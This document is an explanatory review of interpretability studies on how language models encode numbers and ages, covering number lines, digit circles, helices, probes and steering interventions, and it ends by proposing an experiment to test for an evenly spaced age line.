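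Another of their interventions fits the digit account better. They replaced the activation at one digit of 5678 with the activation from the same position in 9999, then let the model add 1234. Replacing it at the 6 gave 7212, which is 5978 + 1234. The probe could decode a running value at that position (56 in one prompt and 99 in the other), but the model answered as if only the single digit had changed. Mistral has a separate token for each digit, which may partly explain this.

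### Is the spacing logarithmic?

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, started from the idea that people picture numbers on a compressed line, with more room for small numbers than for large ones. They sampled numbers from 1 to 20, then from groups of 40 around 100, 1,000 and higher powers of ten. Each prompt gave three examples of the form "a=a" and ended with "x=", where x was the number being tested. They read the activation at the final equals sign.

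Researchers projected the activations onto one direction and compared the gaps between the averages of successive groups of numbers. If the spacing were proportional to value, each gap would be about ten times the one before. Logarithmic spacing would make the gaps equal (a ratio of 1), and a ratio below 1 would mean even stronger compression. They found the direction using both PCA and partial least squares (PLS), which looks for the direction that varies most closely with the numbers. As a control, they repeated the analysis on random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers.

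| Model | Order, numbers (PCA) | Order, letters (PCA) | Gap ratio (PCA) | Gap ratio (PLS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

The gap ratios are all close to or below 1 with PCA, but they are higher in every model with PLS, because PLS favours a direction that reproduces the values. An age probe could hide compression in the same way, which is a reason to report the first component as well as the probe.

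The order scores, which are rank correlations, make the result less clear. In Pythia and Mistral, strings of letters fell into order of length almost as neatly as numbers fell into order of size, so length may account for much of the apparent number line. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in both Goodfire studies of age, numbers were barely in order on the first component, so its gap ratio means little. The groups also include no numbers from 21 to 80, so they don't test spacing across most adult ages.

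*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) covered that range better, with 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, including 19 possible ages below 100. Cacioli averaged each number's activations over five sentences and tried to predict the distances between the averages. At the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variance in the distances, while differences between the numbers themselves explained only 14 to 32%. Logarithms also predicted the distances better at all 16 upper layers in both Llama and Mistral. The number of digits also affected the distances, but less.

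Cacioli found no sign that a periodic code was also needed, but his test could hardly have detected one. Every number in his set from 20 upwards is a multiple of ten, so a circle that tracks the last digit would put them all at the same point. He also presents his result as resolving a conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose probes he describes as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one. But they used only a logarithmic target, so there was probably little conflict.

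### A circle for each digit

If a language model added numbers as positions on a noisy line, most of its wrong answers would be close to the right one. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers at a time and found that most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had just one wrong digit. When Llama compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 94% of the time for the units, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. On a noisy line, pairs that differed in the units should have been much the hardest, because their values are closest together.

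To look for the digits, they trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the numbers up to 2,000, holding out 200. Each probe mapped the activation to a point on a circle,

digit d → (cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10)),

and they read off the nearest digit. From layer 3 upwards, the probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Bases other than ten mostly scored below 20%, except for base 5, at 67% and 72%. The result for Llama is the more surprising one, since its tokenizer has a single token for each number up to 999.

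A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle, each at its own position, gave the right number less than 1% of the time. This is weak evidence against a representation of value, because neighbouring positions on that circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for digits, so the probe needed 200 times the precision.

Levy and Geva turned one digit halfway round its circle, which should add 5 to it, or subtract 5 if it is already 5 or more. Applied to the tens digit in "375 + 0 =", this should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a number close to it in about half. Shifting the activations along a linear probe's direction, by an amount chosen to produce a particular number, succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output more precisely than the line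 does, but the model clearly uses other information too. Levy and Geva suggest that it may hold several redundant representations.

### The helix, and addition by rotation

Rather than choose between a line and circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark combined them. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99, and modelled the activation at the number a as

h = C · B(a),

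B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), cos(2πa/T₂), sin(2πa/T₂), …).

This is the earlier helix with more circles, one for each period T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, fitted by regression, gives each entry a direction in activation space. The period-2 circle separates even from odd numbers, the period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-100 circle completes one turn over the whole range.

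Circles make addition simple because adding numbers means adding angles. Take 39 + 1. On the period-10 circle, each unit is 36 degrees, so 39 is at 324 degrees (nine steps round) and 1 is at 36. They add up to 360, which is the same as 0, so the answer ends in 0. On the period-100 circle, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and 140.4 + 3.6 = 144 degrees, which is the position of 40. There is no need to carry a 1. In coordinates, with x and y as the two angles, the rotation is

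cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that performs the multiplication in these formulas, so the rotation remains a hypothesis.

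The researchers' evidence that GPT-J uses the helix comes from replacing activations. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with a fitted one for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose.

| Replacement activation | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The true activation | 8.34 |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 |
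| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a, with nine terms | 3.09 |

The polynomial, a smooth function of value that includes a straight line, restored less than half as much as the helix. Removing the line from the helix reduced its effect very little. GPT-J therefore seems to rely mainly on the circles for addition. The helix did worse than the principal components on three other tasks, such as dividing by five, so it is unlikely to be the whole representation. The fit for the sum was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

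GPT-J has a nearly straight number line. For 0 to 99, the first principal component rises almost linearly, but it jumps at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the first 50 components, with an R-squared of 0.997, and then added numbers by adding positions on it. For sums up to 100, this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right over 80% of the time.

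This is because an R-squared of 0.997 for the numbers 0 to 99 means a typical error of about 1.6. Comparing the sum of two positions with a third combines three such errors, for a standard deviation of about 2.7. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the result is within half a unit of the truth only about 14% of the time. Circles can tolerate much larger errors. An error of up to 18 degrees on the period-10 circle still gives the correct last digit. The same error on the period-100 circle gives the sum to within five, which is enough to pick the correct number with that last digit.

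When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Both errors leave the last digit correct, as one would expect if the model decoded the period-10 circle correctly but got the overall size slightly wrong.

### How all four accounts can be right

Suppose a model gives each tens digit and each units digit its own direction, and adds a large component proportional to the logarithm of the number. PCA would find the logarithm, and a digit probe would find the digits. A linear probe could also recover the value exactly by giving the tens directions weights of 0, 10 and so on up to 90, and the units directions weights of 0 to 9. It would read 39 as 30 + 9 and 40 as 40 + 0. Its output would rise by 1 between them only because the tens term rises by 10 while the units term falls by 9.

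For 0 to 99, the digit part of this code has a decoding R-squared of 1 and an encoding R-squared of 1/18, or about 0.06. The probe would also work on held-out numbers, as with the untrained digit-splitting model described earlier, so testing on held-out ages doesn't rule out a digit code.

The helix and the digit code are also hard to tell apart. The helix's period-10 circle is the same as a circle for the units digit. Its period-100 circle differs from a circle for the tens digit because the position changes a little with every number, whereas on a tens-digit circle it jumps at 40 and stays the same through 49. But if a probe rotates the period-100 circle by 16.2 degrees, every number lies within 16.2 degrees of the position for its tens digit. The probe only makes a mistake beyond 18 degrees, so without noise it would identify every tens digit correctly from a smooth circle. Kantamneni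 and Tegmark's data give some support to the smooth circle. When they fitted the period-100 circle without the numbers ending in 3, those numbers still landed roughly in their expected positions, with 93 between 89 and 95.

But a periodic pattern alone does not show that a model encodes digits in a usable form. *Convergent Evolution* reports peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every model it examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. People write round numbers more often, so the counts rise at multiples of ten. When the researchers trained a model on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one drawn at the original overall frequencies, the peaks remained but a linear probe could not read the digits. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a larger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet the probe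 could not read its digits either. A ripple every ten years in a plot of age activations could similarly come from people's habit of writing round ages.

### Counting characters in a line

Numerals are written in digits, which makes it difficult to say why a model's representation of them should curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied a quantity that is never written in the text, the number of characters used so far in a line. A model has to track this count to predict the next line break in text with a fixed line width. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped to widths of 15 to 150 characters, and it predicted the breaks well by the third line.

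A linear probe recovered the character count with an R-squared of 0.985, which happens to be the score calculated earlier for ages on a half circle. The average activations for the 150 counts nonetheless lay on a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variance required six principal components, and in the first three the curve looked like a helix. Ten sparse features covered the curve in overlapping stretches, which were wider at higher counts. For example, one feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65.

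Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the curve is useful. One is comparison. The model has to notice when the count i comes close to the line width k, and an attention head does this with a dot product. If both quantities lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing with i and has no peak near the end of the line. On a circle with angle θ per character, the head can rotate one of them by an angle φ, and the dot product becomes

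cos(θ(k − i) − φ).

The head responds most when k − i = φ/θ, which is a fixed distance from the end of the line, whatever the width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the model does have heads that work this way, each with a different offset. A single head could fail to distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several together cover the whole range.

A curve through six dimensions also keeps neighbouring counts distinct without very long vectors. If 150 counts were evenly spaced along a ray from the origin, some vectors would have to be 150 times as long as others, and the rescaling before each layer would undo much of that difference. Giving each count its own direction would use 150 dimensions. The curve does cause some interference, since fairly distant counts can end up with more similar vectors than closer ones.

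Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another in only those dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

A model could use a curved representation of age in a similar way, for example to compare a person's age with a retirement age given elsewhere in the text. Nobody appears to have looked for attention heads that do this.

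### The same curve in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so others have looked for the curve in models with public weights. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters and trained a linear probe at every layer of seven models.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R-squared | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
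| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Most of the models had a smooth, ordered curve, often a helix. The curve was flatter than Claude's, with nearly all the variance in three components, and was clearest in later layers. GPT-2's shape was much less coherent, and models in its family predicted at most 20% of the line breaks.

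R-squared was a poor guide to how well the other models did the task. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R-squared than Pythia 410M but predicted only 36% of line breaks, compared with 64% for Pythia 410M. The Gemma 3 models predicted between 64% and 75%, although the one that Sinii and Balagansky probed had an R-squared below 0.5. Sinii and Balagansky ran no interventions, so their study can't show whether the models use the curve.

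In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene on Llama 3.1 8B. They found a similar helix at the same layer, where three components captured 96.8% of the variance and a probe reached an R-squared of 0.86. Removing those components sharply increased the model's error in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had little effect.

They then trained the model to move its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on the line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. The training must have changed something else that matters, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the exact shape than the first result suggests.

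### Age or number?

Ages from 1 to 99 are also numbers, so a linear probe could read a stated age from any of the four codes even if the model had no representation of how old people are. There is direct evidence that Llama 3.1 8B uses one number code for several kinds of quantity. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) shows that the model works out "six months after August" with the same base-ten addition, in the same neurons, that it uses for plain sums, weekdays and hours. It turns the result back into a month only in late layers. When Todd and colleagues trained the model to do better at such questions, the R-squared for the base-ten circles rose by 0.23 on average, while circles with other periods hardly changed.

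The two Goodfire studies may therefore be evidence about numbers in general rather than age. Wurgaft and colleagues used an addition task, and the geometry might well be the same if Alice had 35 apples and Bob had 7 more. The steering by Bhalla and colleagues is somewhat better evidence about age, because the words they tracked, such as "elderly", make no sense for apples. Even so, the model could represent only the number 42 at the layer they changed and combine it with "years old" later.

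To separate the two, suppose the activation for number n in context c is

h(c, n) = m_c + f(n) + g_c(n),

where m_c depends only on the context, f(n) is the same for every use of the number, and g_c(n) is specific to the context. Most age tests measure f and g together. With suitable control prompts, a researcher can pull them apart:

| Control | Example | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
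| House number | They live at number 42. | Age from the numeral itself |
| Price | It costs 42 dollars. | Age from amounts in general |
| Temperature | It is 42 degrees outside. | Age from another scale with its own meaning |
| Age in words | They are forty-two years old. | Age from written digits |
| Age in months | The child is 42 months old. | How old someone is from the size of the number |
| Life stage | They have just retired. | Age from any stated number |

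A natural first step is to train the probe on ages and test it on prices, temperatures and house numbers. If it outputs 42 for the number 42 in all of these contexts, it is mostly decoding f. The model could still have a separate code for age, so the next step is to take each number's activation in age contexts and subtract its average activation in the other contexts. If a new probe can still predict held-out ages from the remainder, the model also encodes something specific to ages.

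The remainder should also show patterns specific to age. For instance, many things change at 18, so the step from 17 to 18 might be unusually long for people's ages but not for prices.

Some of these controls are weaker than they seem. Writing the age in words removes the digits but probably not the number code, because Levy and Geva found signs that their digit probes also work on numbers written as words. Giving the age in months could fail because the unit also affects activations. Cacioli found that activations were less similar for the same duration in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, than for different durations in the same unit. A probe trained on years might therefore give the wrong age for "42 months" even if the model correctly represents the child's age as three and a half.

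Life stages are the strongest control because the prompt contains no number. A researcher could train a probe on stated ages and apply it to prompts about people who have just started school, left university, become grandparents or retired. These stages don't have exact ages, so the order of the predictions matters more than their R-squared. The model might still infer a typical number, such as 65 for someone who has just retired, but only by using what it has learned about age.

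## Whether the model uses the line it encodes

A researcher who runs controls like these may find a direction that tracks people's ages and not just the numeral in the prompt, but the model may still not use it. As Heinzerling and Inui (2024) write in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, "representation is not a sufficient criterion for computation".

### From "decodable" to "represented"

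The argument from a good probe score to the claim that a model represents age goes roughly like this:

- A linear function of the activations predicts held-out ages, so the activations contain a quantity that tracks age.
- Later layers read that quantity.
- When the quantity changes, the output changes as it would if the person were older or younger.

A high R-squared supports only the claim that the activations contain a quantity that tracks age. In a weak sense, this is nearly always true. Heinzerling and Inui point out that if every prompt has a different activation, some function can recover anything in the prompt from its activation. Requiring the function to be linear makes the claim stronger, because it means a later layer could read age easily, but it doesn't show that any layer does.

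A model can carry information it doesn't use for ordinary reasons. An activation may still contain information from the numeral's embedding. Attention may also copy the age to the full stop, while the layers that produce an answer attend to the numeral itself.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, found a fairly clear case of this in Llama 3.1 8B, which arranges the days of the week in a ring. They gave the model sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}." Early hours rotated a day's activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, by up to 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. The position on the ring therefore contains some information about the time, though phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

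They then used prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation at "Wednesday" along the ring. Moving it halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A random push of the same length had a similarly small effect. But an equally long push along a direction outside the ring that separates late hours from early ones changed the prediction by one to two hours. Both the ring and this other direction encode the time, but the model seems to use only the latter for its prediction.

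Even if a push along the age direction changes the output, the model may not use that direction for age. The push might only disrupt the output, or make every number the model mentions larger.

### Ways to change an activation

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation and letting the model finish its computation. The toy example from earlier shows how the methods differ. Its age direction is v = (0.8, 0.6), and a formal sentence about a 20-year-old has the activation (1.0, 2.0).

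Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation. Adding 4v gives (4.2, 4.4), the activation of a formal sentence about a 60-year-old. If the model uses this direction to represent age, it should continue the text as though the person were 60. A researcher can easily choose a multiple so large that the resulting activation would never occur naturally.

Swapping takes the size of the push from a second prompt. A chatty sentence about a 60-year-old has the activation (5.4, 2.8). Copying all of it into the first prompt would bring the chatty tone along with the age. The alternative is to copy only the age coordinate:

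h_A + (v · h_B − v · h_A)v.

This again gives (4.2, 4.4), so the age changes and the formal tone stays. The age coordinate now has a value that occurs in real text, but if the ages lie on a curve, the combination of that value with the other coordinates may not occur there.

Removing the direction usually means setting the age coordinate to its average, which is 4 here. The activation becomes (2.6, 3.2), the same as for a formal sentence about a 40-year-old, so the model should respond as though everyone were 40. If it does worse at everything, the removal has probably damaged something besides age. If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another copy of the information. GPT-J's number helix is an example of the second, since removing its straight part had little effect while the circles remained.

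All of these need a comparison, because a large enough push in almost any direction changes the output. The usual comparison is a push of the same size in a random direction, which is easy to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically about 1/64, so a random push moves the activations very little along the few directions that affect the output. A stricter and more informative comparison is a push along a direction in which the activations vary just as much for some other reason, such as tone.

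### Changing Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui ran the best-known intervention study on numeric properties. They asked Llama 2 and other models questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" for 1,000 popular people or places per property. The six main properties were birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each question, they recorded the model's answer and the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the model. They fitted their regressions to the model's answers, not the true values, so R-squared measures how well the activation predicts the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

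They used partial least squares, as AlQuabeh and colleagues did for numerals. If the coordinates aren't rescaled, the first component points in the same direction as u, the average change in the activation per unit. Each later component is found in the same way from what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

In Llama 2 13B, seven components predicted birth year with an R-squared of 0.91. R-squared was at least 0.79 for every property except elevation, where it was 0.43. Across models, two to six components were generally enough to reach 95% of the best score. The method found nothing useful when the answers were shuffled or the activations were random.

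To test whether the model uses the line, they took 100 new people or places per property and shifted the activations along one component at a time, in 80 steps covering the natural range. A shift at a single point had less effect, so they applied it across five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the name. The table shows some of the answers for Popper, who was born in 1902.

| Push (share of maximum) | Along component 1 | Along component 5 |
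|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.5 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.2 | 1902 | 1929 |
| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

Component 1 was the most closely related to the model's answers, but component 5 controlled them better. The rank correlation between the size of the push along the component and the year the model gave was 0.91 for component 1 and 0.98 for component 5.

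Averaged over 100 people or places, the rank correlation was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the easiest of the six properties to change, although it was the hardest to decode. Longitude was difficult to change even though it decoded well, perhaps partly because it wraps around at 180 degrees. In these results, R-squared was a poor guide to how much control a direction gives.

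### Side effects

A birth-year direction should change birth years and leave unrelated quantities alone. Heinzerling and Inui checked this by pushing along the direction for one property while asking about another. They used nine properties for this test, including the year a person started work. These are some of the rank correlations for Llama 2 13B:

| Direction pushed | Birth year | Start of work | Elevation | Population |
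|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Start of work | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Elevation | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Population | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

If the model uses its birth-year direction correctly, moving activations along it should also change the year the model gives for when a person started work, since people born later start work later. But moving activations along the population direction changed the model's answers about birth year more consistently than its answers about population, which is hard to explain unless the two properties share something like a general direction for larger numbers.

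Heinzerling and Inui suggest that Llama 2 7B relies mostly on a shared direction of this kind, while the 13B model also has directions specific to each property. They base this on the 13B model's average intended effect of 0.85 and average side effect of 0.58. But the nine intended effects in their published grid average only 0.74, so the evidence for specific directions is weaker than their text implies. An age direction could easily be shared with other properties too, so a researcher should check whether pushing along it also changes house numbers and prices.

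### Why "monotonic" and not "linear"

Heinzerling and Inui call a property linear if the difference between any two activations is a positive or negative multiple of a single vector. They call it monotonic if larger differences in value also go with larger multiples. Neither definition requires equal differences in value to go with equal multiples, and they test the output with a rank correlation, which measures only order.

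The steps were very unequal. Llama 2 13B gives the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000. One tenth of the maximum push raised this to 10 million. The answer then stayed at 1.3 billion for a while, then jumped to 7.5 billion and remained there. The rank correlation was 0.98. Heinzerling and Inui take the jumps and plateaus as a sign that the space is not linear in this direction. They suspect that the causes include tokenization and the frequency of certain numbers in the training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

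The jumps may exaggerate the unevenness, because the experiment recorded only the top answer for each push. If a push gradually moves probability from 1902 to 1929, the top answer stays at 1902 until 1929 overtakes it, then jumps by 27 years. An average over all possible years, weighted by probability, would show whether the underlying change was smooth or abrupt. The jumps are therefore fairly weak evidence against even spacing. A high rank correlation isn't evidence for even spacing either, since it measures only order.

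### Deciding who was born first

A model could have a direction that helps it state a birth year but plays no part in reasoning about the year. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. With five partial least squares components, R-squared exceeded 0.8 for birth year, death year and latitude.

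They then pushed the activation at the second name along the first component and counted how many yes-or-no answers changed. For birth and death years, this changed many more answers than pushing in a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was small, but Llama got only 56% of the latitude comparisons right without the push, so it may not have been comparing latitudes. In all three models, pushes in the later half of the layers had no effect. Modell found much the same when steering release dates.

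The measure counts every changed answer as a success. But if a push makes Messi's birth year later, the answer to "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" should only change from no to yes. A change from yes to no would be evidence against the direction, but it would still be counted as a success. The results show that the direction affects comparisons, but they are weaker evidence that it acts as a birth year.

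The same set-up could test whether the model spaces ages evenly along the line. If it does, reversing its answer to "Is Alice older than Bob?" should take twice as large a push when Alice and Bob are 20 years apart as when they are 10. This test needs only yes-or-no answers, and it doesn't depend on how the model writes numbers.

### A push that changes the uncertainty too

As described earlier, straight-line steering between ages sometimes produced unnatural outputs. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a simpler setting in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the curve, so its "belief" had a known mean and spread.

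With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth but clearly bent curve. Probes distinguished the means with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby values, which wouldn't happen if a single direction encoded the mean across the whole range.

The researchers then steered from 300 towards 700 in a straight line. When the output's mean reached 500, its spread was much too large. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A researcher who recorded only the mean would have concluded that straight-line steering worked.

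This could also mislead a test of age. If a push from 30 towards 70 makes the model give each of those ages a probability of one half, the average answer is 50, the same as if the model gave 50 a probability of one. A test should report the standard deviation as well as the average, because it is 20 years in the first case and zero in the second. The setting is artificial and contains only lists of numbers, so ages in ordinary prose may behave differently.

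### Is there anything between the points?

Fitting a line or a curve through centroids assumes that the points between them mean something. Gupta and colleagues ran their weekday study mainly to test this. Wurgaft and colleagues had found that the output changed smoothly as they steered around the weekday ring, but they steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps, hardly at all near each day and then rapidly on the way to the next.

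They also measured how much tiny changes at layer 2, in any direction, alter the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven low points around the ring, one at each day. Earlier studies had found that natural activations tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so the result suggests seven separate states more than a continuous ring.

The researchers also found no text that fills the gaps between the days. Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" produced activations closer to the centre of the ring, but still in the direction of one of the two days. In about 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding text moved all seven days together and rarely moved one day towards another.

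This result may not apply to ages, because days of the week are discrete and part of the stepped pattern came from the tokens for the weekday names. But people nearly always state ages in whole years, so a model may not learn to represent anything between 42 and 43. Small steps at every year would hardly matter, since 99 of them look much like a slope, but steps at 30, 40 and 50 would matter more. Wurgaft and colleagues steered ages at layer 28, so an experiment at an early layer could give a different result.

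### Separating straight parts from curved ones

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) proposes a way to split an activation into straight and curved parts without knowing which concepts it contains. The method uses the activation's tangent directions, which are the directions it moves in when a concept changes slightly. If a concept lies on a ray from the origin, its activation is a·c for a fixed vector c, and changing a moves it along c, parallel to the activation itself. If the concept lies on a circle around the origin, its activation is (cos t, sin t), and changing t moves it along (−sin t, cos t), at right angles to the activation. Projecting an activation onto its own tangent directions therefore keeps the parts that lie on rays and removes the parts that lie on such circles.

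One test of this used a small network trained both to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a short list of numbers. The network used circles for the addition and stored the list along rays. Keeping only the tangent part left the list intact but reduced the addition to chance. Removing the tangent part preserved the addition but badly damaged the list. This is a much better removal test than one that only makes a model worse, because each removal damaged one ability and preserved the other.

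They couldn't check the split this way in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so they used a readout that estimates which words an activation makes more likely later on. The tangent part usually gave a readout at least as good as the whole activation did. Arithmetic was an exception in two of the three models. In OLMo 2 7B the discarded part gave the better readout, and in Llama 3.2 3B neither part did as well as the two together. They also showed that retraining can change this readout while leaving the model's output almost unchanged, so the readout is not direct evidence of what the model uses.

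For a stated age of 42, a researcher could estimate the tangent by subtracting the activation for 41 from the activation for 43. Projecting onto this tangent would keep the age coordinate if ages lay on a straight line, but lose it if they lay on an arc around the origin. The result depends on where the origin is, as Mackey and colleagues acknowledge, so an arc centred elsewhere could look partly straight.

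### The same direction later in a conversation

Most of these experiments use short prompts. In a long conversation, a direction may stop representing the same thing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" After a few exchanges in which the user declared it "opposite day", false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

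They then added opposite-day prompts to the training data to find a direction that would hold up under them. The direction they found still reversed in two role-playing conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one about chakras, but only for questions on the topic of the conversation. Answers about basic science mostly stayed in place. Replaying a script the model hadn't written had the same effect. Steering along such a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

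Whether an answer counts as true may depend on the role the model is playing, and a stated age probably depends on this much less. But context could change an age line in more ways than by reversing it. If z is the position along the age direction, a researcher could fit

z = a + b × age

separately after different conversations. A change in a would shift every age, a change in b would stretch or squeeze the line, and a negative b would reverse it. One useful test is a long conversation about dogs followed by "He is 12 years old." If the position is now closer to that of an elderly person than a child, the direction encodes something more like stage of life than years.

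### Behaviour that changes in a step

Even if a model has a straight age line and uses it, its behaviour may not change evenly with age. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models that accept images to rate how pleasant 900 photographs were, from 1 to 7. They prompted each model to imagine being 18 to 29, 30 to 59, or 60 and older.

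When the youngest and oldest bands got different ratings for an image, the middle band matched the youngest in 39% of cases, so the whole change came at age 60. It matched the oldest in about 28% and fell between the two in only 19%. Ridoy and colleagues assign the bands typical ages of 23.5, 44.5 and 67, so if ratings changed steadily with age, the middle band's average would be 48% of the way from the youngest band's to the oldest's. For the median model, it was 16%.

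Three bands are too few to locate a step precisely, and the phrase "60 years old or older" may itself suggest old age. Rounding makes exact matches common, though it shouldn't affect the averages much. The study looked only at outputs, so it can't show whether these models encode age on a line.

A straight line inside the model could produce such a step. Suppose a later layer turns age into the probability of the word "retired" by the formula

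p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(age − 60)/2)).

Shifting the activation ten years along the line from 30 leaves the probability near zero, while the same shift from 55 raises it from 0.08 to 0.92. This difference does not mean that the ages are unevenly spaced on the line. The right comparison for each shift is with what the model does when the prompt itself gives the older age.

### An experiment that could count against an age line

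This comparison suggests a test. Let g(age) be the model's output when the prompt states an age, and s(age, d) its output when the prompt states that age but the researcher pushes the activation by d years along the line. If the model uses an evenly spaced age line, then

s(age, d) = g(age + d)

for every starting age, whether or not g is itself a straight line. A simple score is one minus the sum of (s(age, d) − g(age + d))², divided by the sum of (g(age) − g(age + d))². It is 1 if the push does the same as changing the prompt, 0 if it does nothing, and negative if it makes the match worse. Suppose the probability of "retired" is 0.05 at age 50 and 0.80 at age 70. If a 20-year push from 50 gives 0.65, the score is 1 − 0.15²/0.75², or 0.96.

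The direction should be u, fitted on some ages and templates and tested on others. The researcher should first correct for the numeral itself, as in the previous section, so that u doesn't just mean "larger number". The push should come fairly early in the model, so that later layers can still use the changed activations. It should cover the number's own token and the tokens after it, because otherwise attention can still retrieve the original age from an unchanged token.

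The prompts should ask about things that depend on age without asking for the age itself, such as whether Maria is at school, working or retired, whether she is older than Bob, and what year she was born if it is now 2026. For numerical answers, the researcher should record the full probability distribution and compare both its average and its spread. The researcher should also test swapping the age coordinate between prompts and removing the direction. Removing it should make the model treat everyone as being of average age.

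The researcher needs to compare the line with random directions of the same length, a direction with similar natural variance, and a path along the curve through the centroids. Asking unrelated questions, such as what Maria's house number is, would reveal side effects. Repeating the tests after a long conversation would show whether the direction is stable.

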